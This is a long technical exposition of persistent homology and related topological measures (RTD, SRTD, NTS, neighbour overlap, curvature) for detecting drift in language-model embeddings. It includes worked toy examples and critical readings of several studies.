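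Persistent homology uses only distances within a cloud, so it can compare clouds from models whose hidden states have different coordinates or different numbers of dimensions, which MMD can't do directly. For the same reason, it can't detect some of the simplest changes. If every embedding in a stream moved by the same amount in the same direction, the barcode would stay the same, but the distance between averages would show the change.

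H0 also overlaps with single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly joins the two closest groups and draws the merges as a tree, or dendrogram. The H0 bars end at the heights of those merges. *Persistent Homology and Applied Homotopy Theory* (2020) treats the dendrogram as the right counterpart of connected components for a finite set of points, and presents how to describe holes similarly as the next question. The total length of the finite H0 bars equals the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. A finding that rests only on H0 is therefore about the gaps between neighbouring points and clusters, and an ordinary clustering program could reproduce it.

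### Turning bars into numbers

Barcodes are awkward to use in statistics. Two clouds may have different numbers of bars, the bars have no natural order, and Otter and colleagues note that even the mean or median of a set of barcodes is hard to define. Most researchers therefore summarize each barcode as a curve or as one or more numbers, and their choice of summary partly determines which changes a detector can detect.

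The simplest is total persistence, the sum of the bar lengths:

P = Σᵢ (dᵢ − bᵢ),

where bᵢ and dᵢ are the birth and death of bar i. It increases both when there are more bars and when they are longer, so a high value might come from one large hole or from hundreds of tiny ones.

Persistence entropy describes how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. If ℓᵢ is the length of bar i and pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ is its share of the total, then

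E = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is 0 when there is only one bar and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of bars, when all the bars are equally long. It stays the same if we enlarge the whole cloud, but it depends on the number of points, because n distinct points always give n − 1 finite H0 bars. A cloud of 160 points can therefore have an H0 entropy of at most ln 159 ≈ 5.07, which is also the value Malhotra and colleagues report for random noise.

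| | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
| Finite H0 bars | three, 0 to 1 | four, 0 to 0.791 |
| H1 bars | one, 1 to 1.414 | none |
| Total persistence, H0 | 3.000 | 3.162 |
| Total persistence, H1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Persistence entropy, H0 | ln 3 = 1.099 | ln 4 = 1.386 |
| Persistence entropy, H1 | 0 | undefined |

The H0 entropies differ only because B has one more point, and the H0 totals are close because B has more bars, but they are shorter. The H1 total reflects the hole, but simpler statistics would also separate these two clouds. Every point of A is 0.707 from the average, while B has one point at distance 0 and four at 0.791. The average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is 1 in A and 0.791 in B. The example proves that a mean and a covariance can miss a hole, but not that only topology can find it.

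A persistence landscape keeps more of the barcode. Each bar becomes a tent-shaped function that rises from zero at its birth, peaks halfway along and returns to zero at its death:

Λᵢ(t) = max(0, min(t − bᵢ, dᵢ − t)).

The first landscape function is the height of the tallest tent at each scale t, the second is the height of the second tallest, and so on. For A's H1 bar, the first function peaks at t = 1.207 with a height of 0.207, and all the others are zero. Chazal and Michel credit the method to Peter Bubenik (2015). It is useful mainly because researchers can average landscapes over many samples and apply standard statistics to them. The average of A's and B's H1 landscapes is a tent half as tall as A's over the same interval, which is a valid curve even though no barcode produces it.

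Fay and colleagues summarize each barcode with 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are the mean, minimum, first quartile, median, third quartile, maximum and standard deviation of five quantities: the deaths of the H0 bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the H1 bars. The other six are the total persistence, the number of bars and the persistence entropy, each computed for H0 and for H1. Ten of the numbers describe H0 and 31 describe H1. The ratios don't depend on the scale of the cloud. For A's loop the ratio is 1/1.414 = 0.707, and it would be the same if the square were ten times larger.

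Malhotra and colleagues say they use the same 41 features, but they list 19 for H0, 21 for H1 and the ratio of the two bar counts. The lists can't be identical, so comparing the two studies number by number would be a mistake. Some entries are also redundant. They compute every barcode from 160 points, so there are always 159 finite H0 bars unless two points coincide. The H0 count is therefore constant, and the ratio of counts is the number of loops divided by 159.

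Fay and colleagues' list of 41 features also contains far fewer than 41 separate pieces of information. They dropped features that were strongly correlated with others, and for the model Mistral 7B this left only 4 to 9, depending on the layer. The number of H0 bars survived at all five layers, probably because every sample had 4,096 points. That would make the number nearly constant, and a constant doesn't correlate with anything.

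Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, a preprint, go further and reduce the barcode to a single number, which they call perforation:

φ = H₁ ln 2 + H₂ ln 3 + H₃ ln 5 + …

Here H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ the number of enclosed cavities, and so on, and the weights are the logarithms of successive prime numbers. One can recover all the counts from φ because e^φ = 2^H₁ × 3^H₂ × … has only one prime factorisation. Each cloud consists of the tokens of one sentence. In LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens during training, while that of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero.

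Fitz and colleagues prove that perforation stays the same when a shape bends or stretches without tearing. The proof applies to the number of holes in a fixed shape. But they count bars computed from a finite cloud of points, and moving the points slightly can change that count. Take the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side, with all sides of length 1. There is no H1 bar, because the shared side appears at the same scale as the other four. If the shared side stretches to 1.01 while the others stay at 1, a loop opens at 1 and closes at 1.01. Perforation then jumps from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, as it would for a large hole.

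### The distance between two barcodes

One can also compare two barcodes directly, by matching the bars of one to the bars of the other at the lowest possible cost. In the usual convention, matching a bar from b to d with a bar from b′ to d′ costs the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. Leaving a bar unmatched costs half its length, which is the cost of shrinking it to nothing around its midpoint. The Wasserstein distance of order q is

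W_q = (min Σ cost^q)^(1/q),

where the sum runs over all matched and unmatched bars and the minimum is over all possible matchings. The bottleneck distance considers only the most expensive item in a matching and makes that as cheap as possible. It is the limit of W_q as q grows.

The H1 barcodes of A and B contain only one bar between them, which has no match, so the Wasserstein and bottleneck distances are both 0.414/2 = 0.207. In the best matching for H0, three bars of A pair with three of B, and the bars in each pair differ by 1 − 0.791 = 0.209. B's fourth bar is unmatched and contributes 0.395, while the endless bars match each other exactly and contribute nothing. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is therefore 3 × 0.209 + 0.395 = 1.02, the order-2 distance is √(3 × 0.209² + 0.395²) = 0.54, and the bottleneck distance is 0.395.

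The unmatched H0 bar exists only because B has an extra point, which is a good reason to compare clouds of equal size. Programs differ in how they measure the distance between bars. If they use the straight-line distance between points in the persistence diagram, an unmatched bar contributes its length divided by √2, and the H1 distance becomes 0.293.

### The stability theorem and its limits

Embeddings always contain some noise, and a description of shape would be of little use if a slight disturbance could change it completely. *A statistical framework for analyzing shape in a time series* (2023) credits the original stability theorem to David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer, and calls it the cornerstone of statistical work on persistent homology. For Vietoris–Rips barcodes, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, state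 it as

d_B(X, Y) ≤ 2 d_GH(X, Y),

where d_B is the bottleneck distance between the barcodes of clouds X and Y, and d_GH is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the clouds themselves. To find the latter, we pair the points of X with the points of Y so that every point has at least one partner. The distortion of a pairing is the largest difference between a distance in X and the corresponding distance in Y. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves.

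The bound holds because edges and triangles appear at similar scales in both clouds. If no distance changes by more than ε, any edge or triangle in X at scale r has its partner in Y by scale r + ε, and the same holds from Y to X. A hole that closes in one cloud at scale r must therefore close in the other by about r + ε, and likewise for its opening. The argument uses only the changes in pairwise distances, so it should also cover cosine distance, which isn't a true metric.

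If every point moves by at most δ, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2δ, so each end of a bar shifts by at most 2δ in the best matching. If the corners of A each move by 0.01, the loop still opens between 0.98 and 1.02 and closes between 1.394 and 1.434. Removing the loop requires a bottleneck distance of at least 0.207, so at least one corner must move by 0.104 or more.

This guarantee still allows large changes when we add a point far from all the others. If we add a text at the centre of A, the centre joins every corner at 0.707, and the four triangles fill as soon as the sides appear, so the loop never forms. This is consistent with the theorem, because the new point is far from every corner, which makes the distance between the clouds large. In a dense ring of radius 1, one point at the centre wouldn't remove the loop, but it would end the bar at 1 instead of about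 1.73. A single odd text can therefore change an H1 bar a lot, even though it would barely move the average of a thousand texts.

Chazal and Michel describe a remedy, the distance to a measure, which replaces the distance to the nearest data point with an average distance to the nearest k points. If k is 100 and one of 1,000 points moves by a distance D, the new distance function, computed with a root-mean-square average, changes by at most 0.1D anywhere. The method adds another setting to choose, k, and a large k can blur small holes.

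The theorem also bounds only the largest change in any matched or unmatched bar, while most summaries depend on all the bars. Suppose an H1 barcode has one bar of length 0.5 and we add a hundred bars of length 0.005. The bottleneck distance between the old and new barcodes is only 0.0025, but the number of bars goes from 1 to 101, total persistence doubles, and persistence entropy rises from 0 to 3.0. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 0.25, a hundred times the bottleneck distance. In high dimensions, random points produce many short loops by chance. So when a study reports a change in entropy or in the number of loops, the stability theorem alone is no reason to think that the change is more than noise.

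Different clouds can also have the same barcode. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a line, while (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a right angle, yet both sets have two finite H0 bars from 0 to 1 and no loop. Like MMD, a barcode does not record which text lies where in the cloud, so a loop that appears at two successive layers may involve different prompts at each. A variant of persistent homology called zigzag persistence can follow features from one layer to the next.

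A bar also need not correspond to a meaning. Suppose the horizontal axis in A separates medical texts from travel texts, and the vertical axis separates formal from casual ones. The four corners are the four combinations, and the loop exists because no text is in between on both axes, not because anything in these meanings is circular. The same loop would appear if the axes were the length of a text and whether it ended with a full stop. Someone has to read the texts around the hole to find out whether the loop reflects their meaning. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to interpret the semantic content of their loops.

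Otter and colleagues warn that the common practice of treating long bars as signal and short ones as noise is not correct in general, and they point to applications where short and medium bars were the features of interest. A long H1 bar means that a hole stays open over a wide range of distances. The hole might come from a real gap in the subject matter or from how the researchers collected the texts.

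### Computing cost and subsampling

Persistent homology requires more computation as the number of points grows. A cloud of n points has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles. That is 12,720 edges and about 670,000 triangles for 160 points, and 8.4 million edges and 11.4 billion triangles for 4,096 points. Doubling the number of points multiplies the number of triangles by about eight. The number of dimensions affects only the calculation of distances between points. After that, 4,096-dimensional hidden states require hardly more computation than points in a plane.

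Fay and colleagues write in one place that the size of the complex grows like 2ⁿ and in another that the computation scales quadratically. The first describes the number of possible simplices (points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents), while the second matches the size of the distance table. For H1 the program needs only edges and triangles, so the number of simplices it may have to consider grows with the cube of n. Ripser, the software used in both language-model studies, has shortcuts that avoid storing most of them. H0 needs only the minimum spanning tree and takes much less computation. H2, which describes cavities, requires tetrahedra, whose number grows with the fourth power of n, and both studies stop at H1.

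One smaller complex, the alpha complex, restricts each ball to the region closer to its own centre than to any other point, which removes most of the overlaps. But finding those regions soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions rises, so the alpha complex is mainly useful in two or three dimensions and not for raw embeddings.

The usual solution is to take random subsamples, compute a barcode for each and study the collection. Fay and colleagues had a test set of more than 62,000 examples. At each layer, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 hidden states from normal inputs and another 64 from manipulated inputs. Malhotra and colleagues had only 250 prompts in each category and drew 64 subsamples of 160. Two of these smaller subsamples share about 102 points on average, so the 64 barcodes are far from independent. Malhotra and colleagues warn that treating them as independent greatly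 exaggerates statistical significance.

Theory supports subsampling because, under mild assumptions, a sample's barcode approaches that of the underlying distribution as the sample grows. To see how large a sample they needed, Fay and colleagues varied its size at one layer of Mistral 7B. Barcode summaries from the same kind of input became more alike as the subsamples grew, and the results for 1,000 and 1,500 points were nearly the same. This is encouraging, but the test covered one layer of one model and compared whole summaries, so it doesn't establish that any particular loop would survive subsampling.

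Subsampling can easily remove a loop that depends on a few points. If a subsample of A omits any one corner, the remaining three points have two sides of length 1 and one of length 1.414. The longest side completes a triangle that is filled in as soon as it appears, so no hole forms. Smaller subsamples also leave wider gaps between points, which tends to lengthen the H0 bars even when the distribution is the same. Comparing 160 points from one checkpoint with 250 from the next could therefore show apparent drift in a model that hadn't changed.

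## Comparing two representations of the same texts

An ordinary barcode does not record which point is which. Suppose the words A, B, C and D sit at successive corners of a square, and A and B then swap places. The words still occupy the same four positions, so the barcode does not change. But each word has a different pair of nearest neighbours, with A now next to B and C instead of B and D. If a model update swapped the meanings of two words in this way, a method that uses only the shape of the cloud would detect no drift.

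We can call it topology misalignment when two representations of the same items differ in which items lie near one another, form groups or enclose holes. The term doesn't seem to have a settled use. *RTD-Lite* (Tulchinskii, Voronkova et al., 2025) comes closest to defining it, describing the bars it computes as misalignments between the cluster structures of two graphs. *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (2025) uses "structural misalignment" more loosely, for clusters that look mixed in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings.

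The meaning of "alignment" also varies. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which different models, layers or training conditions produce similar representations of the same inputs. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), which uses persistence landscapes to test for concept collapse, also compares models with human knowledge structures. None of this concerns misalignment in the AI-safety sense, where a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

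### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The simplest way to keep track of the items is to list each one's k nearest neighbours in both representations and compare the lists. Yan and colleagues describe the usual comparison as a Jaccard similarity, the measure applied earlier to the words of two texts. If N(i) and N′(i) are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two representations, the overlap is

J(i) = |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|.

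In the square with k = 2, A's neighbours are {B, D} before the swap and {B, C} after it. The sets share one word out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. B, C and D have the same overlap. This is the lowest value possible in this example, because any two pairs chosen from three words share at least one word.

If s of a text's k neighbours are the same in both representations, its overlap is s/(2k − s), so keeping five out of ten gives 1/3, not 1/2. The overlap expected by chance depends on k and the number of texts. With 750 prompts and k = 10, two unrelated representations would have an average overlap below 0.01. With four texts and k = 3, the overlap is always 1 because each text's neighbours are the other three.

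Neighbour overlap can miss changes that a barcode shows. Suppose a one-dimensional model puts "doctor" at 0, "hospital" at 1, "salamander" at 10 and "frog" at 11, and an update moves the two animals to 100 and 101. Each word keeps its nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 the overlap is 1 for every word. But the longest finite H0 bar grows from 9 to 99.

Overlap can also fall when the model's outputs have not changed. The harmless change of coordinates described earlier divides the second coordinate of each toy sentence by ten. This changes the hospital sentence's nearest neighbour from the doctor sentence to the salamander sentence. The other two sentences keep their nearest neighbours, so the average overlap is 2/3. A change of neighbours is therefore evidence of drift only if we have some reason to trust the distances.

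For a more detailed comparison, Yan and colleagues use mapper graphs, another tool from topological data analysis. They sort the points by a chosen quantity, by default the length of the vector, and divide its range into overlapping intervals. They then cluster the points in each interval, draw a node for each cluster, and link clusters that share points. They do this for both representations, then link nodes across the two graphs that share items. If one cluster links to three in the other graph, the group has split.

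One example compares word representations from the last layer of BERT-Base, an older language model, after two and six rounds of fine-tuning. Unlike a single score, the method shows which words moved together. But the graphs depend on the intervals and clustering settings, and the evidence for the method consists of case studies and preliminary feedback from experts. The method is better suited to exploring a suspected change than to deciding whether a change has occurred.

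### Representation Topology Divergence

Serguei Barannikov and colleagues published Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) in 2022. It applies persistent homology to two representations at once and keeps track of which items in one correspond to which items in the other. Like CKA, it can compare representations with different numbers of dimensions.

The calculation starts with two tables, w and w̃, which give the distance between every pair of texts in the first and second representations. Researchers usually divide the distances in each table by their 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of them don't exceed, so that a difference in overall scale doesn't dominate the result.

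They then build a combined graph in which the distance between texts i and j is the smaller of the two:

min(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ).

At scale r, the combined graph joins two texts if they lie within r of each other in either representation. It therefore contains every edge in the first representation's graph, plus any extra edges from the second. If an extra edge joins two groups that are separate in the first graph, the two representations group the texts differently at that scale.

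To find all such disagreements, the program makes a larger table with two copies of every text, one with the distances of the first representation and the other with the combined distances. The links between the copies cancel the features that the first representation and the combined graph share, so the barcode of the larger table, called a cross-barcode, contains only the differences. A bar for a disagreement about groups begins at the scale where the combined graph joins them and ends at the scale where the first representation joins them.

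The sum of the bar lengths is RTD(w, w̃). Since this compares only the first representation with the combined graph, the usual score repeats the calculation with the roles exchanged and takes the average:

RTD = [RTD(w, w̃) + RTD(w̃, w)] / 2.

Tulchinskii and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original method, simplify the calculation by comparing only groups. Their version needs nothing more than minimum spanning trees:

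RTD-Lite(w, w̃) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, w̃)),

where MST is the total length of the tree. Computing time grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes thousands of texts manageable.

In the earlier example, the doctor and hospital were at 0 and 1, and the salamander and frog were at 10 and 11. If the second representation swaps the hospital and the salamander, the barcode doesn't change. The shortest tree in the first representation has two links of length 1 and one of length 9, for a total of 11. In the combined graph, the doctor and the frog are each at distance 1 from both the hospital and the salamander, so three links of length 1 connect all four. RTD-Lite is therefore 11 − 3 = 8, which comes from a single bar running from 1 to 9. Swapping the roles of the two representations gives 8 again. The 0.9 quantile is 10.5 in both tables, so the rescaled score is 8 / 10.5 ≈ 0.76.

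The method also identifies the links responsible for a bar, so someone can read the texts involved. One can also trace the bars of an ordinary barcode to particular points, but not to a difference between two models' representations of the same texts.

RTD-Lite doesn't detect the swap in the square. After A and B change places, every pair of words is at distance 1 in at least one of the two representations, so the combined graph has six links of length 1 and a shortest tree of length 3. The original square also has a shortest tree of length 3, so the score is 0. Full RTD can detect the swap if the program compares loops as well as groups, because the hole in either square stays open until distance 1.414, while in the combined graph it is filled as soon as the links appear at distance 1.

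### How well these scores track change

The original RTD experiments covered both images and text. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes tests on two kinds of image classifier. The RTD between a partly trained network and its final version fell as training continued. RTD also detected images that the experimenters had altered to differ from the training data, and it correlated with how often two trained networks disagreed in their predictions. The survey adds that this correlation needs more experiments. These results are several years old and concern image networks much smaller than current language models.

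Tulchinskii and colleagues presented RTD-Lite at the AISTATS conference in 2025. In one test, they placed 500 points on a circle, then moved them onto as many as five concentric rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring arrangement. RTD and RTD-Lite closely tracked the number of rings, but CKA did not.

A second test gave a less clear result. Tulchinskii and colleagues split a single cluster of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle of radius 10 and compared each arrangement with the original. CKA moved erratically. RTD-Lite changed steadily, but it fell as the number of clusters rose. They suggest that many clusters on a circle begin to resemble one cluster again. The geometry gives this some support, since neighbouring centres are 20 apart with two clusters but only about 5.2 apart with twelve.

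Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, repeated the test and regard the falling score as an anomaly. They also object to RTD for other reasons. Its two directions can give very different values. If the animals in the four-word example move from 10 and 11 to 100 and 101, RTD-Lite without rescaling is 0 in one direction and 90 in the other, because the combined graph always keeps the smaller distances. The score also has no upper limit and can grow with the number of texts, so scores from 160 texts and from 750 are not comparable. A few odd pairs with very long bars can account for most of the score.

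Their first remedy, SRTD, compares the combined graph with a second graph that uses the larger of the two distances for every pair. This second graph joins two texts only when they are close in both representations. The simplified version is

SRTD-lite = MST(max(w, w̃)) − MST(min(w, w̃)),

and it gives the same value in both directions. It detects the swap in the square, because the graph of larger distances has a shortest tree of 1 + 1 + 1.414 = 3.414, compared with 3 for the combined graph.

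The second remedy, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), uses the order of distances instead of their sizes. It takes every pair of texts linked in the shortest tree of either representation, ranks those pairs by distance in each representation, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The result lies between −1 and 1. This version is called NTS-E. A variant, NTS-M, ranks the pairs by the scale at which they join the same group.

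| | A and B swap in the square | Hospital and salamander swap | The animals move from 10 and 11 to 100 and 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode | unchanged | unchanged | longest finite H0 bar grows from 9 to 99 |
| Average neighbour overlap | 0.33 (k = 2) | 0 (k = 1) | 1 (k = 1) |
| RTD-Lite, rescaled average | 0 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| SRTD-lite, rescaled | 0.29 | 2.48 | 0.30 |
| NTS-E | depends on tie-breaking | −1 | 1 |

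SRTD-lite gives almost the same score to the first and third changes, so the score alone can't distinguish a change in which words exchange places from one in which every word keeps its nearest neighbour. NTS-E separates the second and third changes perfectly, but it doesn't show that the two pairs have moved apart.

Wang and Hu applied NTS to 17 language models. They ran 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and 1,000 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, through the models and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer. With NTS, the pattern of similarity between layers was much the same for models within each of four families, including Llama and Qwen. With CKA, this was true only of the InternLM family. When they compared different models, CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs outside the Llama family, so it did little to distinguish them.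 NTS values were more spread out.

DeepSeek's R1 distilled model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on the outputs of a larger model. It is quite unlike the Qwen2.5 family when measured by CKA, but similar when measured by NTS-E. Wang and Hu conclude that distillation changed the geometry but preserved the order in which texts join into groups.

This is a reasonable reading of the result, but the comparison favoured NTS in some ways. The researchers used the sixth layer because it separated the models best, and they standardised each dimension of the hidden states before computing NTS. They judged the patterns between layers from coloured charts. It is also unclear whether a good drift measure should give the distilled model and its parent a high similarity score. If the training changed what the hidden states represent, CKA's low score might be correct, and a measure that scores a model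 as similar to its parent may be insensitive to the changes a monitor is meant to detect.

The language-model results also concern NTS, not RTD. In an experiment on small image networks, Wang and Hu found that SRTD-lite sometimes rated an early layer as closer to the final layer than a middle layer was, and they advise against using the RTD family for detailed comparisons of layers. NTS uses only the shortest trees, so it doesn't consider loops. Its language-model results therefore describe only how texts group together, which ordinary single-linkage clustering also describes.

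### Comparing shapes without matching the points

Sometimes there is no list matching the items in one representation to those in the other. In *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, Draganov and Skiena (2024) compared the vocabularies of different languages without translations to find out whether the shape of a language's word embeddings carries information about the language, even without word labels on the points.

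Researchers who build bilingual dictionaries from embeddings often assume that two languages' clouds differ only by a rotation or reflection. Others have found further differences, and researchers dispute whether these are real or come from poor training data. Earlier studies measured these differences with the bottleneck distance between H0 barcodes. By the stability theorem, half this distance can't exceed the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the clouds, so a large value proves that the shapes differ.

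Draganov and Skiena used 300-dimensional FastText embeddings of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each of 81 Indo-European languages. They computed barcodes for groups, loops and cavities, measured the distances between languages' barcodes in four ways, and built family trees from those distances. If the barcodes contained only training noise, these trees should resemble the languages' accepted family tree no more than expected by chance.

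They built 144 trees by varying the settings and scored each against the accepted tree with six measures, which gave 864 comparisons. For each comparison, they shuffled the names of the languages on the tree 100,000 times. In 484 comparisons, the unshuffled tree was closer to the accepted tree than at least 95% of the shuffled trees were. Chance alone would give about 43 such results on average, although the comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same embeddings. In one comparison, the unshuffled tree was closer than all 100,000 shuffled trees. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 100,000, which is still below 1% after multiplying by 864 to allow for the number of comparisons.

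The signal is real but weak. Draganov and Skiena describe their trees as not very precise and expect traditional comparison of related words to do much better. The bottleneck distance performed worst of the four, probably because it is sensitive to outliers. In English, one isolated token, "U-", distorted the H0 barcode. Barcodes of cavities sometimes did better than those of groups or loops, but they take much more computation and are hard to interpret.

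It is also unclear which property of the languages the barcodes reflect. Related languages often have similar grammar and are often spoken near each other, and Draganov and Skiena suggest that geography or structure might correlate with the barcodes better than ancestry does. The quality of the embeddings could also affect the results. The strongest results came from the 50 languages with the most Wikipedia articles, so the signal doesn't depend on the languages with the least text. But they acknowledge that more careful training might remove the signal.

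The study shows that barcodes can reflect properties of a whole vocabulary without word matching, but not that they can detect a change in one word's meaning. They would miss an exchange like the one in the square.

### Neighbour change and curvature

In the preprint *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory*, Russell (2026) tries to relate several kinds of drift that other researchers have measured separately. The theory describes a set of words or texts at one time by the distances between them and by a graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours. Drift is a change in the distances or the graph over time.

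Russell distinguishes translational drift, the movement of an item, from rewiring drift, a change in its neighbours. To measure rewiring drift, he describes each item by a set of shares that add up to one. He assigns a share α to the item itself and divides the rest among its neighbours, either equally or according to their similarity. Rewiring drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new shares. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are equal.

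In the square, suppose α is one half and each of a word's two neighbours receives a quarter. When A and B swap, the rewiring drift is 0.25 bits for all four words. The maximum, 0.5 bits, would occur if a word kept neither neighbour. The translational drift is 1 for A and B but 0 for C and D, which stayed where they were. Measuring only how far each word moved would therefore miss the change in C's and D's neighbours.

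The other two kinds of drift, dynamical drift and process drift, both involve a process. Dynamical drift occurs when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Russell distinguishes between movement away from the original text and movement around it, because a text can keep changing while staying at a fixed distance from the original. For example, two chains of rewrites could each settle at distance 1 from the original but in opposite directions, which puts them 2 apart. Process drift is the additional change when someone intervenes in a system that is already changing, such as by filtering its outputs or retraining it for safety. The result can depend on the order in which the intervention and the system's other changes occur.

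Russell also uses coarse Ricci curvature to describe whether a link lies inside a group or forms a bridge between groups. For two linked items x and y,

κ(x, y) = 1 − W₁(mₓ, m_y) / d(x, y),

where mₓ and m_y are their shares, d is the distance between them, and W₁ is the least total distance over which one must move the shares of x to turn them into those of y. This is a Wasserstein distance between the shares and not between barcodes. For A and B in the square, we can move one quarter from A to B and another from D to C, each over a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.5 and the curvature is +0.5.

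A bridge has lower curvature. For example, suppose two texts are at 0, x is at 1, y is at 2 and two more texts are at 3. The three neighbours of x get equal shares, as do the three neighbours of y, and α is again one half. Most of the shares of x must cross the gap, so W₁ is 4/3 and the curvature is −1/3. Bridge mass is a weighted sum of the negative curvature of an item's links, ignoring links with positive curvature. Russell expects it to be near zero for most words because true bridges are rare.

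The theory makes five predictions:

- Items with a low average similarity to their nearest neighbours will undergo more rewiring later.
- Large rewiring will be concentrated among items whose links have already shifted towards negative curvature.
- Interventions that stabilise a system will raise local curvature and reduce later rewiring, and destabilising ones will do the reverse.
- Chains of rewrites that cross regions of negative curvature will switch between groups more often, and the effects of disturbances will last longer.
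- Where the order of an intervention and the system's own change matters more, different schedules will lead to larger differences in stability and in the risk of rewiring.

Russell reports no tests of these predictions and explicitly leaves performance to later work. He does state in advance that a prediction fails if it doesn't improve forecasts on new data compared with simpler measures and controls, including controls for word frequency. This standard is useful, especially because the different kinds of drift could otherwise fit almost any result.

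The first prediction relies on average similarity, not on curvature, which Russell uses mainly for description. If the prediction succeeded, it would therefore support a statistic that takes little compute, rather than curvature. It could also succeed because of noise. A word with no close neighbours may have many candidates at nearly the same distance, so a little noise in the embeddings could change its list of neighbours even if its meaning stayed the same. Training two sets of embeddings on texts from the same period and measuring how much their neighbour lists differ would test this.

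## Telling a real change of shape from an artefact

Persistent homology finds loops in almost any cloud of more than a few points, including a random one. A change in a barcode may therefore come from noise, from how researchers sampled the texts, or from a change in wording or length that didn't affect the meaning, and there is a control for each of these.

### Distances in many dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, describe a case in which the method misses a real loop. They put points on a circle of radius 1 in a space of 50 dimensions and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. Without noise, the distances between points range from almost 0 to 2, and the hole closes at about 1.73. The noise adds 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the average squared distance, so neighbours are about 2.5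 apart and opposite points about 3.2 apart. The loop should last only from about 2.5 to 3.0, while the distance between two neighbours varies randomly by about 0.25 either way. In the resulting persistence diagram, the true loop is indistinguishable from the spurious ones.

This effect is called distance concentration. As the number of noisy dimensions grows, all distances approach the same value, and the differences that define a shape become small relative to the distances themselves. The stability theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to help here. The noise moves each point by about 1.8, so the theorem only limits the shift in each end of a bar to about 3.5, twice the length of the original bar.

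*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a fixed number of points and a growing number of dimensions. The bars for loops move to ever larger scales while their lengths stay bounded, so the barcode no longer describes the original cloud. The proof assumes equal noise in every dimension. Hidden states vary mostly in a few directions, so the problem is probably milder for them, but it is still a concern for a cloud of 160 points in 4,096 dimensions.

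Small random differences between nearly equal distances also create loops. Malhotra and colleagues sampled points from a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, matching the number of points and dimensions of their hidden states. The sample had about 238 loops (H1 bars), all due to chance, and its H0 entropy was close to that of the fine-tuned models. Finding 200 loops in a model's hidden states is therefore no evidence of structure, so they rely on how their 41 features change together rather than on any single feature.

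*On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022) conjectures that noise bars follow the same probability law whatever distribution the points come from, and uses that law to test each bar separately. If the conjecture holds, researchers don't need to simulate a new null model for every dataset. But it is unproven, and earlier theoretical work suggested that the noise depends strongly on how the points are generated.

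### Null models and dimension reduction

A Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction is an easy null model to reject, because real embeddings are never spread so evenly. A stricter null model is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the data. It keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most but removes any clusters, holes or curvature.

Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, used this stricter null on 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts. For each window of posts, Kaleche compared the H1 signal with that of simulated clouds. The p-value is the share of simulated clouds with a signal at least as strong as the real one, and its median was about 0.95. Kaleche calls the loops indistinguishable from the null. If the test was one-sided, however, data that matched the null would give a median near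 0.5, so a median of 0.95 suggests that the real embeddings had weaker loops than Gaussian noise with the same covariance.

He then reduced each window to about 8 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Eight was his estimate of the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends near a typical point. In windows that covered several topics, the median p-value fell to 0.03. He concluded that researchers must reduce the dimension before they compute loops.

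Later in the paper he softens this claim. In a detection experiment with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, one of his barcode summaries worked better as he kept more dimensions, and another already worked well at nine. He also repeated the comparison with the null and got median p-values of 0.17, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.53 at 9, 15, 30 and 50 dimensions. None of these is significant, but he notes that the test had little power at his sample size. He concludes that the null-model analysis supports reduction but the detection task doesn't require it. The 0.17 at nine dimensions also makes the earlier 0.03 look less secure, although the embedding model and the windows were different.

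Dimensionality reduction can create loops as well as reveal them. A coil has no loop, but it looks like a circle from one end. Kaleche needed 160 PCA directions to keep 90% of the variance, so a projection onto eight discards a good deal of it, and some of the loops it shows may not exist in the full space. A Gaussian null doesn't rule this out, because a Gaussian cloud has no coils to flatten.

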